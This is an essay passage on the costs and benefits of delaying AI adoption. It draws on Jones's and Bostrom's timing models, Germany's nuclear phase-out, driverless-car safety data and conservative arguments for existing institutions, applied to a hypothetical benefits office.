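People who wait for better evidence about AI go without its benefits while they wait. If those benefits include new medicines, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that a delay lasts *T* years, that AI would have brought a benefit of *B* in each of those years, and that waiting might prevent an irreversible loss of *L*. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than:

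BT / L

If the benefit is 1 a year and the loss would be 100, a two-year delay has to cut the risk of that loss by 2 percentage points to break even. A delay that cut the risk from 10% to 7% would be worthwhile, but one that cut it from 10% to 9% would not. If the loss were 1,000, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough. If it were 20, the delay would have to cut the risk by 10 points, which is impossible if the risk starts below 10%.

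The hypothetical benefits office saves 6.4 million euros a year in wages by adopting its AI system, so a two-year wait costs 12.8 million. If an irreversible failure would cost 200 million, the wait is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than 6.4 percentage points. It may not lower the risk at all if nobody tests the system during those two years.

To compare the cost of delay with a risk of death, we can use two figures from the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023): a typical American estimate that values a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, and average consumption of about $40,000 a year. If AI would make a 40-year-old 10% richer, a two-year delay would cost her $8,000. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers her chance of being killed by more than 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250. Higher incomes alone are therefore a weak reason to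 accept a risk of death. The case against waiting is much stronger if AI would also save lives.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to use AI.

An average American values a year of life at about six times her yearly consumption, and that multiple rises as she gets richer. The planner should stop when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 when growth is 10% and the risk is 1%.

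How soon the planner stops using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The planner then uses AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 (log utility has a coefficient of 1), extra consumption loses value faster, and well-being has an upper limit however much people consume. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

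If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5. Because this is below 6, the planner never starts, even under log utility.

In a second model, all the risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
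| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who already has plenty gains little from a second house but may gain a lot from living another century.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the extinction risk that a planner would accept from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because future generations would live longer too.

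Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up", and the halved death rate is also an assumption. The models are still useful for showing how the disagreement depends on the benefits people expect from AI. Someone who expects mainly cheaper goods should accept very little risk of extinction, but might accept a lot if they expected AI to cure cancer.

The limits in the table also come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. A planner who would accept a 29% risk today should still wait five years if waiting would cut the risk to 10% with little loss. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing to his model. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code did not always find the best policy, and in the corrected version a pause is sometimes best.

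### Why it matters whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for great patience, and more than 20 years later he argued for much less. The arguments are compatible because he counts different people in each.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that lowering the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of other star systems by over 10 million years. If people could one day settle those systems, every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives, even on his most conservative estimate. But extinction would lose the entire possible future, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last.

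In the break-even rule, this means setting the loss at more than a billion years of benefits. The conclusion follows only if creating a happy person is about as important as saving one, and if lives in the distant future matter nearly as much as lives today. Many people reject at least one of these views.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about people already alive would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. Bostrom (2026) works out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day without it.

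He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

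People can also launch later, when the risk may be lower. In his basic model, the benefit of waiting another year depends heavily on how long someone would otherwise live. The table applies his formula to a 20% chance of catastrophe and adds the result from his 2003 paper.

| Whose interests count | Fall in risk that justifies waiting a year |
| --- | --- |
| Someone with 10 years left | 7.9 points |
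| An average person with 40 years left | 1.9 points |
| Someone with 60 years left | 1.3 points |
| Everyone who might ever live | Less than 0.0000001 points |

An elderly patient and her granddaughter can agree about how dangerous AI is and still reasonably disagree about when to launch it. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

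### How long Bostrom would wait

His fuller model values benefits less the later they come, at a rate of 3% a year. It also treats life after a successful launch as twice as good as life today, and gives less weight to each additional year in an already long life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk, relative to its current level | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
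| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

The best launch date for AI is latest when progress on safety is moderately fast or the starting risk is extreme. If progress is very slow, there is little reason to wait unless the danger is high, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In many cases, the risk is still high at the recommended launch date. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best policy is to launch after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about one in five.

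Bostrom also expects researchers to learn more about safety once they have the finished system to study, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing before wide use ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months after the system exists, then at 25% a year for the next year, which would reduce a 20% risk to about 10%. These rates are guesses. If researchers made faster progress before the system existed, or learned little from it afterwards, there would be less reason to hurry.

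### How much depends on the assumptions

The 97% limit falls under quite pessimistic assumptions but remains substantial. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing the new medicine, launching would still give a longer expected life at any risk below about 77%. If the medicine added just 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Discounting the future at 3% a year matters more, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. The limit falls from 97% to about 44%. With the one-in-ten chance of new medicine as well, it falls to about 7%. Someone with ordinary doubts about both the medicine and the value of very distant years could therefore reject a risk that is well below the limit in Bostrom's simplest model.

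The comparison also assumes that medicine would otherwise improve little. If less dangerous AI could provide most of the medical benefits, far fewer people would die during the wait for superintelligence. Bostrom tests this by assuming that death rates fall, before the launch, to the same very low level that superintelligence would bring. In one example with a 50% starting risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 if the planner discounts the future at only 1.5% a year. Governments could therefore make delay less harmful by speeding up medical research while they hold back the most dangerous systems.

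An average can also hide who bears the loss. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could be read as the share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. A launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each would then raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, which few people would call an improvement. His later models reduce this problem by giving less weight to extra years in a long life, but they don't remove it.

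The most basic objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future generations. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, perhaps leaving nobody alive today. People also care about what happens to humanity after they die. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole of ethics, but that it may be part of a sensible position, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. Another commenter cited a survey in which participants, when asked directly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

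Both sides have a point, but the critic's is stronger. People can care more about their parents than about strangers in the year 3000 and still think it very bad if nobody is alive then. Even modest concern for future generations makes a large difference, because extinction would affect so many of them.

Most decisions about adopting AI have much lower stakes on both sides. A court that waits two years to let AI draft judgments isn't denying anyone a 1,400-year life, nor would it risk extinction by adopting AI sooner. The break-even rule still applies, but the court would be weighing the harm of slower trials against the harm of unjust ones.

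### What Germany's nuclear phase-out cost

Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity in the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and its last three reactors in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data from power stations to estimate what would have happened without the earlier closures. They found that coal power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost to society at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from early deaths caused by fossil fuel air pollution. An earlier draft estimated about 1,100 extra deaths and a cost of $12 billion a year.

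Suppose a severe accident would cost 500 billion euros, well above the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. By the break-even rule, the closures would have had to lower the chance of such an accident by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points a year to justify their cost. The world has had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten or so reactors closed by the end of 2017 would together have had about a 0.1% chance of one each year. By this rough estimate, the closures cost Germany at least six times what the added safety was worth.

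The estimate is open to dispute. Nobody can identify the people who died, because the researchers calculated deaths from changes in pollution. The gap between the draft and published figures shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it strengthened political backing for wind and solar power, an effect that a comparison of power stations over a few years would mostly miss. Germany might have avoided many of the deaths by closing coal plants first.

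The harm from delaying AI depends partly on what people use instead, and a familiar alternative can be more dangerous than the technology they fear. If a hospital postpones an AI system that reads scans, its patients' safety depends on how well its tired radiologists read them.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

Driverless cars provide some of the best evidence that delaying AI can lead to avoidable deaths. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash record of Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. In a separate study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

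Waymo's own staff took part in both studies, although the company must report serious crashes to the federal regulator, which makes them hard to hide. Comparing the cars with human drivers is difficult because people don't report every minor crash, and Waymo chose where its cars would drive. For most of this period, it carried passengers mainly on city streets in places with mild weather. The distance is too short to say much about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one over the distance in the first study.

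One company's record also doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safe. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by a rival company, Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because, it said, the company had withheld information, and Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide. The withdrawal was easy because passengers could still take ordinary taxis.

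Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared a government allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, the earlier start saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. They assumed that the cars would improve with use. A run of early deaths could undermine this result if it turned the public against the technology.

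A short delay can do most of its harm after it ends. Driverless taxis cover a tiny fraction of the more than three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, so banning them for a year would cause few additional deaths during that year. But suppose they would eventually prevent 30,000 road deaths a year. If the ban pushes back every later stage of their spread by a year, about 30,000 more people die in total, mostly long after the ban has ended. Far fewer die if manufacturers use the time to prepare and then catch up.

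The same reasoning applies to an AI system that speeds up drug research, but much less to one whose benefits would soon level off or whose faults would spread as more people adopted it.

### Can a pause become permanent?

If people can end a delay whenever they like, the most they lose is the time. Bostrom worries that they may be unable to end it. He suggests that a pause presented as a brief chance to catch up on safety could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. People might keep putting off the launch, as they would a swim in cold water. Each generation of leaders might also be healthy enough to wait a few more decades, leaving their successors in the same position.

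A pause could also do lasting damage in other ways. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Researchers could lose their jobs and take their expertise elsewhere. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden and dangerous once it ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require surveillance that governments would then keep for other purposes.

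Bostrom argues for these dangers without offering much evidence, but two historical cases provide some. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of their noise. No president ordered an end to the ban until 2025, though engineers had by then spent years working on quieter aircraft. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and he and every president since have renewed it.

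Other pauses ended much as planned. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed on conditions for resuming most of them. Italy's block on ChatGPT and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were also short. In each case, the people who wanted to resume were still working in the field and knew roughly what they had to do before they could restart.

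Nuclear power shows why it matters whether expertise and equipment survive. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden decided to close all its reactors by 2010. It had closed only two of the twelve when parliament dropped the plan in 2010, and the other ten were still running. Italy shut its last reactors in 1990 and has not opened one since, although several governments have wanted to. A country that may want to resume a technology needs to keep its engineers. For the same reason, a benefits office needs to keep its caseworkers if it may later want to stop using a technology.

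Who imposes a pause also affects how easily it can end. Bostrom finds a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive, partly because it ends by itself once rivals catch up. A government can impose a longer pause, with a greater risk that it outlasts its purpose. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would be the hardest to end, because no country could go ahead and show the others the benefits they were forgoing.

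Most organisations can end a delay much more easily than they can undo adoption. A benefits office that has waited two years still has its caseworkers and can buy an AI system next month, probably a better one. An office that adopted AI two years ago has to rebuild most of its staff before it can go back. The advantage of waiting matters less in medical research, where the deaths of patients who needed a delayed medicine are as permanent as any harm from adopting too soon.

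The comparison is also much closer for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI. Losing control of a superintelligent system would probably be harder to reverse than any treaty, because it could lead to human extinction, while treaties have collapsed before. But a ban enforced by permanent surveillance could also do serious and lasting harm, and it would be a poor way to prevent a modest risk.

Legislators can make a pause easier to end by writing in an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win a new vote to extend it. They could also keep paying for safety research and allow small trials, which would preserve expertise and produce evidence for that vote. But with an expiry date, companies may wait out the pause, and it could lapse while the danger remains because legislators can't agree on an extension.

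## Is a conservative presumption in favour of existing institutions justified?

The break-even rule requires an estimate of how much a delay would lower the risk, and a ministry often has no estimate it can defend. In that case the burden of proof matters, and a conservative presumption puts it on whoever wants to replace a working institution. This presumption rests on the merits of the existing institution, whereas the precautionary principle concerns the dangers of something new.

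Conservatives have defended the presumption on at least three grounds: that old institutions contain knowledge nobody can fully state, that people enjoy what they are used to, and that a good thing can be worth keeping even when a slightly better one is available. Only the first argument is very strong for a benefits office, and the other two matter more for courts, schools and universities.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

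Edmund Burke, the British politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, thought that revolutionaries overrated what they could work out from general principles. He believed that customs and institutions contain a "latent wisdom" that builds up over generations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Conservatism*. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly that central planners lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses that phrase to argue against AI regulation.

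The English essayist G. K. Chesterton turned the idea into a rule in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would let him do so only after finding out what it was for.

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have corrected a long-lived institution many times as its faults came to light.
2. Its staff therefore follow some useful practices without being able to say why they are useful.
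3. Anyone who designs a replacement can build in only what people are able to state.
4. The replacement will probably lose something useful, and nobody can say beforehand what.

Conclusion: whoever proposes the replacement should have to justify it, and should proceed gradually.

Suppose the caseworkers at the hypothetical benefits office always telephone a claimant before refusing a claim. The calls take up hours every week, and the AI supplier suggests dropping them. Nobody remembers that the office introduced them because many claimants who missed a deadline had been unable to read the letter. A manager who followed Chesterton would try to find out why the office makes the calls before abolishing them. The caseworkers also have the kind of local knowledge that Hayek described, and may know, for example, that a nearby cannery always pays its seasonal workers two months late.

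AI answers this argument better than older software did, because it casts doubt on the third premise. Programmers once had to write down every rule. A model trained on 100,000 past decisions can pick up patterns that no caseworker ever stated, perhaps including the one about the cannery, though it can pick up unstated prejudices just as easily. It can also learn only from what the office recorded. If a caseworker sorted out a misunderstanding by telephone and the file shows only an approved claim, the model cannot learn that the call mattered.

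The first premise is also weaker than it looks, since people correct only the faults they notice and have the power to fix. The Post Office kept prosecuting subpostmasters for years because the people who knew about the fault either had no power or had reasons to keep quiet. An institution's age is therefore good evidence of its quality only if complaints about it have usually led to corrections.

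Even if all its premises hold, the argument supports gradual change rather than none. Burke thought that a state must be able to change in order to preserve itself. The benefits office could satisfy him by automating one kind of claim at a time and finding out what each old practice was for. This takes staff time, and some of the practices will turn out to have no purpose.

### Keeping what people know and enjoy

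The British philosopher Michael Oakeshott made a different case in his essay "On Being Conservative" (1962). He described conservatism as preferring the familiar to the unknown and "present laughter to utopian bliss", without claiming that old arrangements contain hidden wisdom. Corey (2017), in *The Conservative Disposition in a Revolutionary Age*, similarly calls the core of conservatism a "disposition to appreciate", though she also thinks traditions contain wisdom.

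1. People get much of their satisfaction from things they know and are used to.
2. A change is certain to take some of that away, while its benefits are only possible.

Conclusion: the would-be innovator should have to show that the benefits will probably outweigh the loss.

This is hard to apply to the benefits office, because few people enjoy claiming benefits. Some claimants may value a caseworker who knows them, but someone who has waited six weeks for rent money has little to appreciate. Oakeshott accepted that the conservative disposition is weak where the present offers little to enjoy.

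The caseworkers may well be fond of the old arrangements. Bushnell's doctoral thesis, *Order and the Reason to be Conservative* (2022), defends conservatism on other grounds, but argues that attachment to the status quo can't give everyone a reason to preserve it, because people value the same institution differently. This seems right for public services. The caseworkers' enjoyment of their jobs counts for something, but it is a poor reason to make claimants wait. Oakeshott's argument is stronger for something like a village school, where the children, parents and teachers might all be sorry to lose the lessons they know.

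Oakeshott also preferred small, slow changes to large, fast ones, and remedies for specific defects to general plans for improvement, which is useful advice even for people who don't share his temperament. If caseworkers often misread irregular earnings, the office could use AI to check those claims and leave the rest alone. He would have been much more suspicious of a ministry that wanted to "transform" the whole service. But some benefits come only from reorganising everything, as factory owners found with electricity.

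Oakeshott thought a person could consistently be conservative about government and radical about almost everything else, so his essay is not an argument against new technology in general. That view is one reason *Michael Oakeshott* (2016), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that calling him a conservative invites misunderstanding. Someone who shares it could welcome AI in music or medicine and still want people to decide benefit claims.

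### Keeping a good thing when a better one is on offer

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them.

Suppose an old library is worth 10 on some scale of value, and a city could demolish it and build one worth 11. Someone who only wanted as much value as possible would demolish it. Cohen would have a reason to keep it. His argument can be put in three steps:

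1. People value some things as the particular things they are, or because of the part those things play in their own lives, and not just for how much value they contain.
2. A replacement is a different thing, however good it is.
3. Replacing a valuable thing therefore involves a loss that the extra value of the new one doesn't simply cancel.

Conclusion: there is some reason to keep an existing valuable thing, even against a somewhat better replacement.

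He also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve or control everything.

The bias isn't absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes in its review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay. If the new library would be worth 50, Cohen's view allows the city to build it. But he declined to say how much weight the bias should have against other considerations. Harry (2007) partly disagrees with him about this in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post otherwise enthusiastic about the argument. The omission is serious for a minister, who needs to know whether a gain of 10% or 100% is enough.

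*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that our judgments about Cohen's examples are no better evidence for his view than for ordinary theories of value, though it then offers a different example that does support his view. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives the idea a stronger justification. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking those attachments is painful, which is a reason to favour a thing somebody is attached to over one that nobody is. This version is easier to use, because a government can ask who is attached to an institution and how much they would mind losing it. However, it doesn't imply that old institutions are especially valuable, since people also become attached to things of little value.

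Cohen's argument gives little reason to preserve the benefits office if an AI system could get money to the right people more accurately, since that is mainly what the office is for. The argument applies better to juries. Many people value having citizens judge one another, apart from how accurate the verdicts are, so there could be some reason to keep juries even if an AI were slightly more accurate. But a defendant wrongly convicted by a jury could reasonably reply that her freedom matters more than other people's attachment to the custom. Cohen did not extend his conservatism to questions of justice, so he would probably have had some sympathy with her.

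### Is this just status quo bias?

A simpler explanation is that people overrate whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state. In one study they describe, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their less reliable service, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Some of the second group may have adapted to power cuts, for instance by buying generators, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

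Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something should explain why the present amount happens to be about the best. Without a good explanation, we have reason to suspect the bias. They designed the test for debates about raising human intelligence, but it can also apply to AI adoption.

The share of American businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points between November 2025 and October 2026. Suppose a minister thinks that either doubling or halving that pace would be harmful. She then has to explain why a pace nobody chose is about right. She might answer that firms are the best judges of when to adopt, which is a real explanation, but competition can push firms to adopt earlier than any of them would like.

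People who want slower adoption pass this version of the test easily, because they aren't defending the current pace. They have more trouble when the test is applied to how much of an office's work to automate. A manager who opposes any use of AI but wants to keep the office's existing software should explain why the level of automation before AI was ideal.

She could answer that the office has developed through trial and error, so its present arrangements are probably close to the best available. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument about the human body. Evolution has probably made the heart about the right size, because animals with badly sized hearts died. But they point out that conditions change, and that evolution favours reproduction rather than happiness. Both objections apply to institutions. A procedure that made sense for paper files may be pointless on a computer. A benefits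 office also survives mainly by staying within its budget and avoiding bad press for its minister, and it can do both while treating claimants badly.

**Transition costs** are a better answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that the United States may be right not to adopt the metric system, even though it is better, because switching would cost so much. They add that people easily exaggerate such costs, which arise once, while the benefits can last forever. At the benefits office, the wage savings would cover the price of the AI system in less than two years. The calculation favours the system less if the office has to replace it every three years, or may one day have to pay to retrain its caseworkers.

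Bostrom and Ord extend their test to deal with transition costs, using a story about a poisoned water supply. The poison slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and people use a safe, permanent treatment to restore it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Nobody would add new poison to prevent this, so they conclude that it would have been good to use the treatment even without the poison.

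Suppose, similarly, that a recession doubles the number of benefit claims, and the office uses AI to keep the wait at three weeks. When the recession ends, the wait will fall to ten days if the AI stays. It would be absurd to switch the AI off just to make people wait longer, but a minister could sensibly do so for another reason, such as doubts about whether it treats claimants fairly. The example shows that shorter waits are good, which hardly anyone denied, but not that the AI is trustworthy. Bostrom and Ord, by contrast, simply assumed that their treatment was safe.

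The other serious reply appeals to **risk**. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty alone does not support the status quo, because a change can turn out better than expected as well as worse. They imagine a tribe of early human ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or science. Refusing to change can also be risky. Greater intelligence might help people survive a pandemic, and so might AI.

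Bostrom and Ord accept that caution is right when the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. People who are reluctant about AI therefore need to explain why the losses would be larger, and the best reason is usually that adoption would be hard to undo. Bostrom and Ord also admit that their reversal test is less decisive for very large changes. It strongly challenges a manager who refuses to let AI decide even 1% of claims in a trial, but is a much weaker objection to one who refuses to hand over all of them at once.

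### How conservatives divide over AI

Conservatives broadly agree that the innovator has to justify the change, but they disagree about who the innovator is. Some think it is the company that releases a new AI model, and others think it is the legislator who wants a law to control it.

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that people have repeatedly greeted new technology with wonder, then fear, then hasty laws, from the printing press to ChatGPT. General rules against fraud and harm already apply to AI, and judges can adapt them case by case. New rules for a particular technology require officials to guess how it will develop, and large companies often shape those rules to suit themselves. Complicated procedures can also make an agency's rules hard to update. He concludes that legal changes should be "rare, modest, and general".

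One of his case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law from 1986. Courts disagreed for years about whether breaking a website's terms of use was a crime under the act, until the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021. This supports his claim that laws can be as hard to undo as technologies.

But an old general rule can also work less well than a special rule for computers. A 1984 English Act required prosecutors who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, partly because it was a nuisance in ordinary cases. Courts then fell back on an older, general presumption that machines work, which helped the Post Office convict innocent subpostmasters.

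Dickinson's argument also gives the benefits office no reason to adopt AI. The office can keep its caseworkers without any new law. Hayek's point about local knowledge might even count against a ministry that replaced 200 people, who know their own districts, with a single system. (Hayek would not have called this a conservative argument, since he wrote an essay explaining why he wasn't a conservative.)

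Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the Trump administration's AI plan, is more torn. *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a tension between his libertarianism and his conservatism that he can't resolve. He opposes nearly all AI regulation, but he has also argued for some guardrails against catastrophic risks, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*. In reply to that article, Ball compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which nobody could have predicted and many people never consented to. He thinks it turned out for the better, but that it would not have been crazy to oppose it at the time. This describes the difficulty fairly, but one good outcome is weak evidence about the next upheaval, particularly one that may happen much faster.

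Several writers in Compact, an American political magazine, want restraint on AI itself. One article defines conservatism as preferring the devil you know and calls AI "the ultimate devil you don't know". In a 2025 article there, Owen Yingling objected to a Republican plan, later rejected by the Senate, to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. He noted that earlier Republicans had supported narrow laws on new technology, such as a 2008 law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers.

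The fullest Compact essay goes further, calling for limits on the spread of AI that imitates human conversation and creative work, and an end to attempts to build superintelligence. Its cleverest argument starts from a belief Dickinson shares, that regulators are often clumsy and biased. If they are, the essay argues, conservatives can't let AI spread now in the hope that regulators will control it later, so they should reject it.

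A weakness of this argument is that officials would have to enforce the rejection too. They would have to decide which systems imitate people too closely, and translation tools or reading aids for the blind might be hard cases. A simple ban may still require less judgment than detailed regulation. The essay mentions human cloning, which laws and social conventions have kept rare.

In *Society is Not Software*, Littlejohn disputes the claim that a permissive AI policy is Burkean. He describes hearing an unnamed senior figure in government AI policy recommend letting AI spread and then passing laws against specific harms as they appeared. The official called this humility and a kind of Burkean conservatism.

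Littlejohn replies that software companies can release a faulty product and fix it later because repairs are cheap. Society can't do the same, he argues, because people lose old skills and form habits, and companies that profit from a technology become powerful enough to block laws against it. He cites phones in schools, where some parents now fight bans because they are used to reaching their children all day. He argues that for Burke, humility meant relying on what earlier generations had learned, and the burden of proof was always on the innovator.

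He seems right about Burke, who wanted reformers to learn from past experience rather than experiment on a whole society to gain more. But the official also has a point, since nobody has inherited much wisdom about machines that can hold a conversation, and people have to learn some of it from experience. They could learn a good deal from a trial in a few schools without changing every childhood at once. Littlejohn doesn't conclude that a federal agency should license every new technology, since he trusts officials' wisdom little more than AI researchers'.

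Other conservatives take a middle position. The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* argues that America should build AI but not let it replace accountable officials where someone's livelihood or freedom is at stake. At the benefits office, AI could advise while a named caseworker made each decision. The office would keep its staff and so lose most of the savings from automation. Naming an official isn't enough by itself, since the radiologists in the mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions.

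The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* recommends "stewardship", with smaller bodies, such as states, trying out AI policies wherever they can and national governments dealing with the most serious risks. A practical advantage the article doesn't mention is that if some states keep human caseworkers, states that replace theirs with AI can learn from them if they need to switch back.

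### When the existing institution is unjust or failing

A presumption in favour of whatever exists would protect bad institutions as well as good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on conservatism describes a "relativistic" version that would make small improvements even to feudalism or fascism if either worked well in some country. The Compact essay admits that conservatives' typical fault is complacency about injustice.

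Burke did not defend every established power, and he spent years trying to have Warren Hastings, the former head of British rule in Bengal, convicted for abuses there. The argument from knowledge also has limits, because it depends on people having corrected an institution's mistakes. If the people an institution harms can't complain effectively, its mistakes go uncorrected and there is little reason to presume in its favour. This applies to many prisons, immigration offices and benefits systems. An untrustworthy AI could also do great harm unnoticed in these places, so the institutions' flaws are not enough to make a strong case for using AI there.

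A presumption can have a definite size. Suppose the caseworkers wrongly refuse 200 claims a week, and a careful trial suggests that AI would wrongly refuse only 80. A cautious manager might worry about harms that the trial didn't measure, such as people who never apply because they have nobody to ask for help. If she thinks this would affect 50 families a week, the AI still does better by 70. If she thinks it would affect 150, the office should keep its caseworkers for now. She could then test her guess by counting applications in the trial area. If she can't name any result that would change her mind, she has already decided and is no longer applying a presumption.

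There are also ways to improve a failing institution without AI. A second caseworker could read every refusal before it goes out, which might catch many of the mistakes. The fair comparison is between AI and the best affordable version of the old institution, because almost any replacement can look good next to an office that a ministry has left understaffed for ten years.

### When AI becomes the existing institution

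If a benefits office uses AI for 20 years, AI will be the status quo. A minister who then wants to bring back caseworkers will be the one proposing change, and conservatives may tell her to prove her case. In the Netherlands, campaigners who wanted paper ballots similarly had to prove that the familiar voting machines were unsafe.

Some conservative arguments for keeping what exists would apply to AI sooner than others. People can come to enjoy a technology and grow attached to it within months. Users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been available for little more than a year. By both Oakeshott's and Quigley's reasoning, their feelings counted in favour of keeping the model.

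The argument from knowledge should take far longer to favour AI. Bushnell distinguishes between what is familiar because it exists now and what experience has tested over time. An AI system that has run for two years is familiar, but it has not yet been tested in this way. If the supplier keeps replacing the underlying model, the system may never build up much of a track record.

Over 20 years, however, the people around the system would develop useful practices. Appeals staff would learn which refusals to recheck, and charities would learn how to word a claim. The AI might also do some useful things that nobody had planned. A minister who abolished it overnight, without first finding out what it does, would make the same mistake as Chesterton's reformer.

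By then the conservative presumption in favour of the old office would also be much weaker. If the experienced caseworkers have retired, and if AI erodes expertise as Hartzog and Silbey fear, the office will have lost the unwritten knowledge that justified keeping it. The minister could hire 200 caseworkers, but they would be trying something new, and Burke's argument would give her little reason to expect it to work.

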